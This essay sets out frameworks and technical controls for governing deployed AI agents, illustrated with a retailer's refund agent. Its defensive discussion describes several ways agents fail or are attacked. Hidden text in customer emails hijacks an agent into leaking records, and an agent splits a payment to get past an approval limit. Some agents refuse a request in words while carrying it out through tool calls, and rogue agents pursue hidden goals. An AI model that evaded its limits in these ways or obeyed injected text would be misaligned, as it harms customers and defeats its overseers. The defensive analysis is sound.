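The deployer first decides whether the task needs an agent. IMDA points out that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better. On the refund desk, the retailer could use a few lines of code to check that 38 days is less than 45, and use the agent for the conversation.

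IMDA then lists factors that affect how bad a failure would be: how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can reach outside systems, how much it can change, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A second list covers factors that affect how likely a failure is: the agent's autonomy, its exposure to outside systems, whether another company supplies it, and the complexity of the task and of the system as a whole. Outside systems appear on both lists because an agent can damage them and because text from them can carry a prompt injection.

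The refund agent scores badly on impact because it handles money and personal data, and its refunds and emails are hard to undo. Its likelihood score is mixed. It follows a written policy and its tasks are short, which helps, but it reads emails from strangers, and the retailer may know little about how the vendor's product works.

IMDA does not weight these factors or set a passing score. After adding controls, the deployer has to judge for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so two retailers with the same agent could reach opposite decisions and both say they had followed the framework.

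IMDA recommends looking for specific weaknesses through threat modelling, which means working out step by step how an attacker might succeed. One method, taint tracing, follows untrusted text through the system. For example, text from a customer's email might go into the agent's summary, then into a note on her account, and then into the instructions another agent reads a week later. A retailer that checks only incoming emails would miss the last step.

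The deployer can then limit the agent's tools, make it follow a fixed procedure, and prepare a way to take it offline. In the case studies, agents at Bank of Singapore draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, but they cannot start work on their own or decide anything about the client. The drug company MSD by default keeps agents that come with purchased software inside that software, because the vendor may not have tested them across other companies' systems. If the retailer took MSD's approach, its refund vendor's agent could not access the warehouse system without approval.

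IMDA has also applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls. IMDA advises against using unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, which would rule it out for the refund desk.

### The Dayos case

Dayos, the automation company, is the framework's clearest example of turning a risk assessment into different levels of autonomy. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of IT ticket on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review, and used the scores to assign it to one of three tiers. The last column below applies the same tiers to the retailer.

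| Tier | Tickets at Dayos | What the agent does there | Equivalent on the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (60% of tickets) | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Proposes a fix and adjusts it until the user is satisfied, with no engineer involved | Looking up an order, reporting a refund's progress |
| 2 (30%) | Changes to the list of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve | Refunds over £100, refunds to a different card, large goodwill credits |
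| 3 (10%) | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | Closing an account for suspected fraud, raising the £100 limit, rewriting the returns policy |

In Tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a designated human reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. Dayos accepts the delay before review because every action in the tier is reversible.

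The £60 coat refund doesn't fit neatly into any tier. A mistake would cost little, but the retailer may not get the money back, so on a strict reading the refund belongs in Tier 2 and an employee should approve it. On the question of realistic review, Tier 1 fits better, because an employee facing hundreds of small refunds a day won't examine each one. The retailer can reasonably put refunds up to £100 in Tier 1, but it is then relying on each loss being small, whereas Dayos relies on being able to reverse the action.

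The customer's confirmation is also a weaker check than the employee's at Dayos, because a customer gains by accepting £60 that the retailer doesn't owe her, whereas an employee has no reason to accept the wrong password reset. The customer's confirmation will catch a refund that is too small or going to the wrong card, but probably not one that is too large.

Refusals are easy to leave out of the tiers because the agent makes them by email without calling the refund tool. A wrong refusal can be reversed only if someone finds it. The retailer could keep refusals in Tier 1 but review a larger sample of them, and move any refusal the customer disputes to Tier 2.

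The 60%, 30% and 10% figures describe the mix of tickets at one company and are not targets. Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing software in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year on licences. It gives no figures for wrong actions and doesn't report what the fortnightly reviews found. It also sells the platform its agent runs on. The case is good evidence that a company can run such a scheme and save money, but it doesn't show that the tiers prevent mistakes.

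### Responsibility and approval

Version 1.5 divides the businesses behind an agent more finely than the usual split between provider and deployer. It separates the model developer, the provider of the platform for building agents, the company that builds the finished system, and the suppliers of individual tools.

If the vendor contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises the deployer to reconsider whether the deployment is within its risk tolerance. A small retailer that can't negotiate the vendor's terms can still choose another vendor, build its own agent, or limit the tasks it gives the purchased agent. Limiting the tasks is often the only option it can afford.

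PwC Singapore's case study shows one way to divide the work inside an organisation. PwC uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner is responsible for whether the agent suits the purpose, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds the system and watches for model changes, and the person using a draft checks it. On the refund desk, the owner could be the head of customer service. The retailer would then know whom to ask if the agent applied an old returns policy, even if another team made the mistake.

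IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything a user has chosen to approve personally. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments and outgoing messages. Taken literally, this means an employee would have to approve the £60 refund and then the email confirming it, even though the refund is below the retailer's £100 limit. But IMDA's levels of human involvement allow such limits, with approval needed only for payments above a set amount, and IMDA accepts that continuous oversight is impractical at scale.

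The advice on asking for approval is more practical. A request should be short, make the risk clear, and leave out raw logs. For the £400 sofa, the employee might see the delivery date, the amount, the rule the agent relied on and anything odd about the account. For complicated plans, it may be better to let the reviewer edit the proposal than only accept or reject it. High-risk approvals can require a written reason. If nobody is available to approve an action, the software should block it.

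IMDA warns reviewers not to rely on the agent's explanation of its reasoning, because it may not reflect what led to the action. It also suggests monitoring the reviewers, for example by tracking how often they overrule the agent.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how a deployer can require fewer approvals without eliminating them. It reads files freely but needs permission to edit them, and the permission lasts for one session. If a developer has approved a type of command but a later command of that type looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks again. The retailer could similarly let routine refunds through but require an employee's approval whenever the destination card has changed.

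### Technical controls and change reviews

IMDA prefers fixed rules but accepts model-based checks for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content. Its guidance also covers testing and gradual release, and IMDA advises deployers to decide beforehand how to respond to each alert. For example, a minor anomaly can wait for a scheduled review, while a burst of repeated payment requests might pause the agent until someone investigates.

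The case closest to the coat refund comes from Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires. During development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it drew on expired documents, or on old questionnaires based on them. Cyber Sierra reorganised the documents rather than changing the agent, labelling each with its version and expiry date so that the software supplied only current ones. A retailer could do the same with its returns policy, so that the agent never receives the 30-day version and can't quote it. Cyber Sierra says the system cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a Hong Kong financial institution, but it doesn't report how many errors remained.

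Since agents and their surroundings keep changing, IMDA wants deployers to define what triggers a new review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance, or new legal requirements. A reworded prompt may need only a light review, but a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for a new risk assessment immediately.

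When choosing which review a change needs, the retailer would do better to consider how many decisions depend on it than how large the edit is. Changing one number in the returns policy determines the outcome of every return between day 31 and day 45. IMDA warns that small modifications can have large effects.

### What users should know

IMDA advises deployers to tell customers, at the point of contact, that they are dealing with an agent. Customers should also know what the agent can do and decide, how it uses their data, and which human to contact if it malfunctions or they disagree with it. Customers whom the agent has refused need that contact most, because the agent may simply repeat its refusal.

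IMDA also suggests explaining to users their responsibilities, such as double-checking everything the agent tells them. This may be sensible advice for users, but the Air Canada decision suggests that it is a weak defence for a deployer.

Employees who work with agents also need training, including on common failures such as invented facts and repeated loops. IMDA is also concerned that employees will lose the skills to do the work that agents take over. If the refund agent goes offline in January, the busiest time for returns, and nobody remembers how to process a return by hand, the retailer has no fallback.

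Workday, the defendant in the *Mobley* hiring case, supplied the example of good practice on transparency. The company says it gives users of its internal HR agents factsheets on what each agent can and cannot do, and that its recruiting agent explains its recommendations. Workday's case study doesn't test whether users understand the explanations or make better decisions with them.

### The American programme

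The United States has a programme on AI agents but has so far produced little that a retailer can apply directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols through which agents communicate, and researching agents' security and identity. It also promises further guidelines and includes "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the agency's guidelines as voluntary and meant to inform industry-led standards.

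NIST's planned security controls for agents would be the most useful result for a deployer. NIST has a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and private companies may. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that a control overlay is a selection from this catalogue adapted to a particular use. For example, the catalogue includes least privilege, and an overlay could specify how to apply it to an agent's tools. A finished overlay would still be optional, since NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find relevant.

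In August 2025 NIST proposed five control overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents, and hoped to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. At the start of December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent overlays as proposals. The only draft material for a specific use was an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. The project's new name follows a presidential order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't mean the overlays are only for more powerful systems.

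Related work is moving faster. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents identify themselves. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its general AI Risk Management Framework of 2023.

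The most concrete American advice on agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies note that the practices may also apply to deployers. Several would suit an agent on a refund desk, including limiting its access to what the task needs, building a fast way to stop it, rehearsing incidents, and giving outsiders, such as a courier whose booking system the agent has overloaded, a channel for reporting problems.

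The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. Suppose the refund agent can't pay £400 for the sofa without approval, so it issues four refunds of £100. Each passes the software's check, but together they bypass the limit. This would probably count as a control incident. It would not count if an outsider had emailed the agent an instruction to split the payment, because the agencies treat prompt injection as an instruction. The retailer has to prevent both, for example by capping the total refunded on each order.

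NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in security controls. Singapore's framework puts more weight on confusion, error and outside attack. A retailer that accepts the US agencies' assumption has to consider whether its agent could get around the limits set for it, as well as whether it might misunderstand them.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. It sets requirements for an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, roles and routines for controlling AI, but does not set performance levels for particular products.

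An organisation following the standard first decides which activities the system covers. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks to the organisation and, separately, the effects on individuals and society. They compare their controls with the 38 listed in an annex, and record which ones they use and why they left out the rest. The organisation then carries out monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and corrects any problems.

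The separate assessment of effects on people is useful to the retailer because it can show harm to customers that an assessment of the retailer's own finances might miss, such as a refund agent refusing too many claims. The annex also covers event logs, a system's intended use, communication about incidents, and the division of responsibilities with suppliers.

The standard covers agents as it does any other AI system, but it has no controls written specifically for them. The retailer would have to work out for itself how many refunds to approve and what happens when one agent instructs another. Unlike the other frameworks here, the standard allows independent bodies to certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified organisation can still have an agent with the wrong returns policy.

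### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, takes a narrower approach. On 9 December 2025, it released a list of ten risks for agentic applications, which it says hundreds of experts helped shape (OWASP, 2025). The examples below illustrate these risks at the refund desk.

| Risk | What it might look like |
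|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in a complaint makes the agent send out customer records |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its refund tool repeatedly on the same order |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An outsider reaches records through the agent's access |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with a tool the retailer bought |
| Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads the agent to run a harmful program |
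| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a customer's rights influences later refunds |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message from the warehouse agent confirms a return |
| Cascading failures | One wrong date spreads into refunds, emails and accounts |
| Exploitation of human trust | A persuasive summary gets an employee to approve a fraud |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues something outside its task while appearing to work normally |

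OWASP wrote the entries in response to real incidents, such as hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. The list doesn't establish how common or harmful each risk is, so a retailer shouldn't base its own priorities on the list's order.

The security company Aikido reports that OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This extends the principle of least privilege, which limits an agent's access, to the decisions the agent can make. For example, an agent might need the refund tool but not need to choose the refund amount, which ordinary software could take from the order.

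Other organisations have adopted the list quickly. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* links it to a governance framework for finance, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* uses it to explain what the company's own security product detects. A shared vocabulary helps a retailer compare vendors' products, but a product that covers all ten risks may still do little about ordinary mistakes. The list is mainly about security and has no entry for unfair treatment of customers. An agent that refuses a valid refund because of a simple misreading would not clearly fall under any of the ten risks.

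### Guidance for boards

The Governance Institute of Australia, a professional association, wrote its 2026 white paper *Governance in the age of agentic AI* for directors, who answer for how their company manages its risks, and for governance staff. The paper covers the technology, ethics and law, then oversight before and during deployment, and ends with a readiness checklist.

The paper focuses on whether directors can show afterwards that an agent's decisions and actions were reasonable, lawful and in line with what the organisation intended. If the refund agent had wrongly refused 3,000 customers, the board would need, besides a policy stating that humans remain accountable, records of who approved the agent, what tests it passed, how the new returns policy reached it, and who was supposed to notice the refusals.

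The Governance Institute of Australia argues that governance should come before deployment, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Poor risk controls are one of several reasons Gartner gives, alongside cost and unclear business value. The forecast does not show that projects with a governance framework succeed more often. The sponsors of the institute's paper include Diligent, which sells governance software, and the law firm Mallesons, which supplied the questions for boards. Their advice may well be good, but both benefit if boards decide they need more governance.

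### How the frameworks compare

The frameworks differ most in whom they address and in how much they ask an organisation to prove.

| Framework and issuer | For whom | Binding? | Evidence of compliance | Specific to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, IMDA | Organisations that deploy agents | No | No set proof; recommends logs, tests and audits of approvals | All of it, including tools, autonomy, approvals and change reviews |
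| Control overlays, NIST | Organisations that use or develop AI | No | None yet for agents | Two overlays planned, neither published |
| Incident practices, NIST, NSA and CISA | Mainly organisations that train or test advanced agents | No | No set proof; recommends keeping evidence and using outside auditors | Containing, stopping and reporting agents that exceed their limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001, ISO and IEC | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Only if a contract or other rule requires it | Documented system and internal audits; certification optional | No separate controls |
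| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP | Developers and security teams | No | None | Ten security risks |
| Governance in the age of agentic AI, Governance Institute of Australia | Directors and governance staff | No, though directors' legal duties are | No set proof; offers a readiness checklist | Oversight by boards and executives |

A retailer could sensibly use several of these frameworks together. Singapore's framework would help it design the refund desk, OWASP's list would help its security staff look for attacks, and ISO/IEC 42001 would give it a routine for keeping the work up to date.

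### Frameworks as evidence

Most of the frameworks favour limited access, human approval for serious actions, records of what the agent did, and a way to stop it. This agreement is some evidence that the measures are sound, since the people behind it include security specialists, regulators and companies with agents in use. But the frameworks did not reach it independently: IMDA lists OWASP's and OpenAI's guidance among its resources, and the companies that commented on its draft include Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, which sell agents or the software for building them. If these sources share a mistaken assumption, the frameworks will probably contain it too.

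IMDA collects its 14 case studies by inviting organisations to submit examples of responsible deployment, so a company whose controls failed has little reason to submit one. The case studies record what companies say they do, and a few include savings in time or money. Two are more informative because they describe tests that found or looked for specific failures, but none compares the rate of harm with and without a control.

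The retailer could make this comparison by sending a random half of its refunds between £50 and £100 to an employee for approval, letting the other half through, and later checking a sample of both against the policy and the payment records. If the error rates were the same, the approval step would be costing money without making refunds more accurate. The result would apply only to that retailer's agent and staff, but IMDA would learn more from a few dozen results like it than from another round of case studies.

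Guidance arguably has to come before data on how well controls work in real deployments, because nobody can collect that data until agents are deployed, and deployments need some rules from the start. If governments and standards bodies waited for the evidence, customers would bear the risk in the meantime. Much of the advice also comes from older fields. Security staff limited employees' access to databases long before language models existed, and accountants have long required a second signature on large payments.

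This is a good argument for publishing early, and IMDA, which revised its framework within four months, is right to call it a living document. However, the revision mainly added more practices and companies' accounts of them, so it did little to establish which practices work. The argument is also stronger for some controls than for others. If the refund agent has no access to the payroll database, the retailer knows without a trial that the agent can't read payroll records directly. The retailer can be much less confident that an employee will spot one bad request among two hundred good ones, and the frameworks rely on that check for many of the most serious decisions.

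## Identity, permissions and rules enforced while the agent runs

A retailer must not show a customer's records to anyone else. An employee can follow that rule as written, but software needs a specific check at a specific moment, such as comparing an email's recipient with the address on the customer's record before sending the email. Such checks require information about which agent is acting, whom it is acting for, and what it has already done.

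### Who acted

Organisations often give software access through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the retailer's website, its nightly stock update and its refund agent all share one. If a customer's delivery address changes, the database log shows only the shared account, so the retailer can't tell whether the agent, the stock update or an engineer who knew the password changed it. The account also needs the permissions of all three programs, so the refund agent can change stock levels. If the agent starts making mistakes, the retailer can't cut off its access without taking down the website.

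Giving the agent its own identity solves most of this. IMDA advises giving each agent an identity it can prove cryptographically, and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular user. It also recommends a central register that links each agent to an accountable party. IMDA would accept a department or a supervising agent, but a named person is better, because someone has to answer questions and notice when the agent no longer needs its access. On the refund desk, that person could be the head of customer service.

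The register may be long. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) say in *Who Governs the Machine?* that companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one, though most of what they count, such as service accounts and automated workflows, existed before agents did.

Credentials should also be short-lived, because a permanent password keeps working for whoever steals it. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend just-in-time access, which the system grants for one task and withdraws when the task ends. Once the woman with the coat has confirmed who she is, the retailer's identity system could issue the agent a token, a digital pass that covers only her account, allows refunds up to £100, and expires after 15 minutes. The agent then can't open anyone else's account, even if it receives an email with instructions to do so. This applies least privilege much more strictly than a standing permission to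 read customer records. Tokens need protection too, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on that in September.

A token gives access to the right account only if the system has identified the customer correctly. If it confuses two customers with the same name, it will issue a valid token for the wrong account.

### NIST's concept paper

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents rather than invent new ones. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the premise is to treat agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation under shared credentials. The standards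 under consideration serve different purposes, and the last column of the table suggests how the retailer might use each.

| Standard | What it does | On the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that grant limited access | The 15-minute token |
| OpenID Connect | Adds proof of who a user is | The customer's login, and the employee's before an approval |
| SPIFFE, with its implementation SPIRE | Gives running software a cryptographic identity | Proof that a request came from the refund agent |
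| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removing the agent's accounts when the retailer retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from attributes of users and data | Letting the agent read orders but not fraud notes |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects models to tools, using OAuth for authorisation | The link between the agent and the refund tool |

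Much of the paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions. They ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. They also ask whether a user who is allowed to see several pieces of data separately should be allowed to see the answer an agent builds from them. A deployer can use the paper as a list of problems to raise with its vendor, but not as a set of instructions.

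The project would start with agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control them. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help the retailer deal with a customer's personal shopping agent. Customer service is not among its suggested use cases either.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* summarises them and invites further comments, but the draft project description is still to come. In a blog post based on the responses, NIST says many of the challenges have troubled identity management for decades. A retailer that still uses shared service accounts can therefore start fixing them without waiting for the project. Its vendor's products may be the harder problem, because the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops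 identity standards, told NIST that organisations have implemented less detailed control than people expect from identity systems.

### When agents delegate to other agents

The refund agent may ask a warehouse agent whether the coat has come back, and the warehouse agent may ask a courier's agent. If the refund agent hands over its own token, the warehouse agent can issue refunds, and the log will attribute them to the refund agent. If the warehouse agent uses its own access instead, the refund agent may receive data that the retailer never meant it to see.

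A safer design would issue a new token that names both agents and the customer and allows only a lookup of one parcel. OAuth's token exchange extension can record the chain of agents, but under its rules, systems must not use the earlier agents in the chain to decide on access.

According to IMDA, current authentication systems are typically designed for a single individual and work poorly when agents create further agents or act for several people with different permissions. For now, it advises making an agent's authority non-transferable by default. Kurtz and Krawiecka regard every handover as a possible gap in accountability, because companies rarely verify the trust between agents cryptographically or decide who is responsible for it.

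The problem is worse between organisations, since the retailer can't put the courier's agent in its own register. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying that even US agencies have no unified way to establish an agent's identity. For now, the retailer can limit the damage by letting its agent ask other agents for facts but never letting it give them the power to pay.

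### Why a permission is stronger than a prompt

The model receives both the retailer's instructions and the customer's email as text, and bases its next action on all of it. An instruction never to refund more than £100 makes a £400 refund unlikely, but an email claiming that a manager has already agreed to it can make it more likely again. A check in the refund tool compares the amount with a limit that nothing the customer writes can change.

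According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a prompt makes an agent's bad courses of action less likely but doesn't rule any out, while withholding a permission rules out every course that needs it. An agent's refusal of a request is also weak evidence of safety. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a synthesis of 24 sources, cites a study showing that models' refusals in text do not reliably carry over to their tool calls, so an agent could decline a request in words and carry it out anyway.

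Where the check runs also matters. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write and run code could, in principle, bypass a check inside its own program. The retailer should therefore put the £100 check in separate software, make the payment system accept refunds only from that software, and give the agent no tool for running code.

Ordinary permissions, however, depend only on which agent is acting and what kind of action it is attempting, not on what it did before. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email therefore has all the access it needs to leak a record.

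### Paths, policies and violations

Kaptein and colleagues deal with this by making rules about sequences of actions. An agent's path is the list of steps it has taken so far on a task:

$$P_i = (s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_i)$$

Each step has a type, an input and an output. The type can be a call to the language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent. A policy is a function that the software evaluates before the next step:

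$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, with its registered purpose and owner, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes. $\Sigma$ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy $j$, from 0 (no violation) to 1 (certain violation). Whether an action is a violation can thus depend on what came before it.

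The policy function must be deterministic, that is, the same inputs must always give the same result. Otherwise, nobody could later reproduce a decision to block something. The language model can still behave differently from one run to the next, because this variation affects only the path that the policy evaluates.

A component called the policy engine combines the results into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j \left(1 - \pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)\right)$$

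If one policy returns 0.3 and another 0.2, the score is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$. Kaptein and colleagues interpret this as the probability of violating at least one policy, which is correct only if the policies are statistically independent. Otherwise, for example, two rules that react to the same warning sign count it twice. Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it (to ask a person, for example) or blocks it and ends the task.

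An ordinary permission is a special case of a policy that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permission list and 1 if it isn't. A prompt is not a policy in this sense because it doesn't evaluate anything.

### The refund agent's path

Suppose an email about the coat contains hidden text telling the agent to send the customer's record to another address. Under the retailer's path rule, once the agent has read a customer's record, it may email only the address on that record.

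| Proposed action | Ordinary permission | Path rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the incoming email | Allowed | 0 |
| Read the customer's record | Allowed | 0, and the software notes the address on it |
| Email the customer that her refund is on its way | Allowed | 0 |
| Email her record to the other address | Allowed | 1, so the software blocks it |

The path rule can block the email without detecting the hidden text or establishing why the agent is trying to send it. It would also stop an agent that tried to send the email by mistake.

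The retailer could get the same protection more simply with an email tool that can only send to the current customer. I would try that first. It won't be enough once the agent needs to write to other people, such as a courier who has lost a parcel. By then the agent has usually read the customer's record, so the path rule would also block the message to the courier. The retailer could add a separate tool that sends couriers only a parcel number.

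Such details matter in the example rule that Kaptein and colleagues give for data leaks, which scores any message leaving the organisation by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far. If the retailer rates customer records 3 on a scale up to 4, every external email the agent sends after accessing one scores 0.75, including the email telling the customer about her own refund.

Path rules can also cap the total refunded on each order, which requires the software to keep a running total of what it has already paid. If the customer has opened two chats, two copies of the agent may be working on the same order, so the total belongs in the shared record $\Sigma$. In the version built by Kyvvu, the company where all three authors work, this record can lag slightly behind events, and the authors acknowledge that the system may miss violations when many agents act at once. For payments,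 the retailer would want the total updated before the next refund can start.

The engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has approved, and update them after each step instead of rereading the whole path. But it has to receive each action before the agent takes it. If the vendor supplies only logs, the retailer can detect a leaked record but can't prevent the leak.

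Delegation is also unsolved here. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that when a second agent finishes a delegated task, the first should at least receive a record of the most sensitive data the second accessed. They leave open whether the second agent's violations should count against the first.

### Which duties can become rules

Koch and Wellbrock offer a test for whether a written duty can become a runtime rule. Software must be able to observe the event before or as it happens, the rule must be clear enough to decide automatically, and there must be time to intervene without defeating the task. They also ask whether the records would let someone reconstruct the event later. If software can't reliably prevent a breach but the records would reveal it, the duty belongs in later audits.

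Software can easily enforce the approval limit for refunds while the agent runs. It can also enforce the returns window by comparing the delivery date with the policy, although it will enforce an outdated 30-day policy just as strictly as the current one. It can't enforce a duty to treat customers fairly when giving goodwill credits, because people disagree about what is fair, so that duty needs human judgement. The retailer must also control what its vendor does with customers' conversations, but it can't watch what happens on the vendor's servers, so it mostly has to settle this when it chooses the vendor and signs the contract.

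Koch and Wellbrock illustrate the test with an agent that buys supplies for a company. In one variant, the agent relies on an old vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier the company hasn't approved. The company has a list of approved suppliers, but the software doesn't check it when the agent sends the order. The refund desk could fail the same way if the software checks the £100 limit when the agent drafts a refund but the agent can change the amount afterwards.

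### Terminal 3's payroll agent

A deployer can go further and keep sensitive data away from the agent altogether. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes such a design in a case study for IMDA's framework. Its agent runs monthly payroll, including calculating pay and government contributions, checking expense claims and arranging the bank transfer.

Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential. The credential sets out which employees' records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense limits, and a ceiling on the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from other software. The agent can request calculations without ever having access to this data. It works with reference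 codes for employees and general reasons for any problem with a claim.

Every action passes through the isolated environment, which checks it against the credential and blocks it if it exceeds the credential's limits. The system records each step, including blocked ones, in a ledger designed to reveal tampering.

If the design works as described, a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal a salary, because the agent never receives it. This is a stronger guarantee than a rule against disclosing salaries. The payroll could still be wrong if the agent accepts a false expense claim that fits the limits, or if the director sets the wrong ceiling. The case comes from Terminal 3 itself, which sells privacy infrastructure and gives no figures on errors or blocked actions. Larger companies are working on related products. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls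 for AI agents* that Nvidia's platform combines runtime controls with optional monitoring in hardware.

The retailer could use this idea without special hardware. The agent would tell ordinary software which order's refund to confirm, and the software would send the email, taking both the details and the address from that order's record. Even if the agent picked the wrong customer with the same name, that customer's details would go only to that customer.

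### What an audit trail should record

Blocking an action is of limited use in a dispute if the retailer can't show what happened. Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum set of evidence for any action that changes something in the outside world. For a £400 refund on a sofa, it might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the sofa |
|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The refund agent, acting for this customer, with access to her orders only |
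| Policy and decision | Refund limit, version 12; over £100, so approval required |
| State before the action | Sofa delivered nine days ago; no earlier refunds; returns policy version 7 |
| Proposed action | Refund £400 to the original card |
| Result of the check | Paused, then approved by a named employee at 10:42 |
| Effect outside | The payment system's transaction number |
| Link to the full record | A reference to the conversation and tool calls, with optional proof that the check ran |

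Recording the state before the action is easy to overlook. If the returns policy changes the following week, an investigator who sees only the new version may conclude that a correct refund was a mistake. Approvals need detail as well. Koch and Wellbrock describe a case in which the log shows that a purchase was approved, but not who approved it or what the data looked like at the time, so the company can't prove the purchase was fine even if it was.

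The agent should not have permission to edit or delete the log. To make tampering visible, the logging software can add to each entry a short code computed from the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the retailer should regularly store the latest code somewhere else.

A complete log also contains the personal data that the rules are meant to protect, and data protection law limits how long the retailer can keep it. Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting the log in two. Auditors would have broad access to the decisions and policy versions. Only people investigating an incident could see the contents of messages and records, and the retailer would face stricter limits on how long it keeps those contents.

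### Objections and replies

Rules can't express every duty, and the people who proposed these designs don't claim they can. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a duty like fairness often doesn't belong in a runtime rule, and that forcing it into software can make the agent less useful without making it more trustworthy. This is a fair reply, but it leaves many of the hardest duties to human reviewers.

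Tight permissions also stop legitimate work. In another variant of the purchasing example, a rule against unlisted suppliers blocks a genuine emergency purchase that should have gone through an exception process. Policies can also unintentionally combine to block an action that no single policy would have stopped. If 20 policies each return a score of 0.05 for the same action, the combined score is about 0.64, and the engine may block it.

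Kaptein and colleagues reply that a good system has to count usefulness as well as violations. They aim to maximise the total value of completed tasks while keeping expected violations within a risk budget $B$, because an engine could meet any budget by blocking everything. But they measure each task by its violation score at the last step. Their example rule for data leaks returns to 0 once the agent does something harmless, so a leak in the middle of a task might never count against the budget. The retailer would do better to use the highest score among the steps the engine allowed.

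The policy engine can also fail. If it goes down in January, the retailer must either stop all refunds or let the agent work unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues argue that stopping is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls, and they recommend backup systems.

Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan their way around the rules, which in March 2026 they considered a reasonable but fragile assumption for current agents. NIST, the NSA and CISA have since advised assuming the opposite, and I think a deployer should follow that advice. Kaptein and colleagues suggest having the engine simulate an agent's likely next steps before allowing the current one, but they don't know whether this can be made reliable. A deployer can deny the refund agent code tools and cap the total paid on each order without having to predict what the agent will do.

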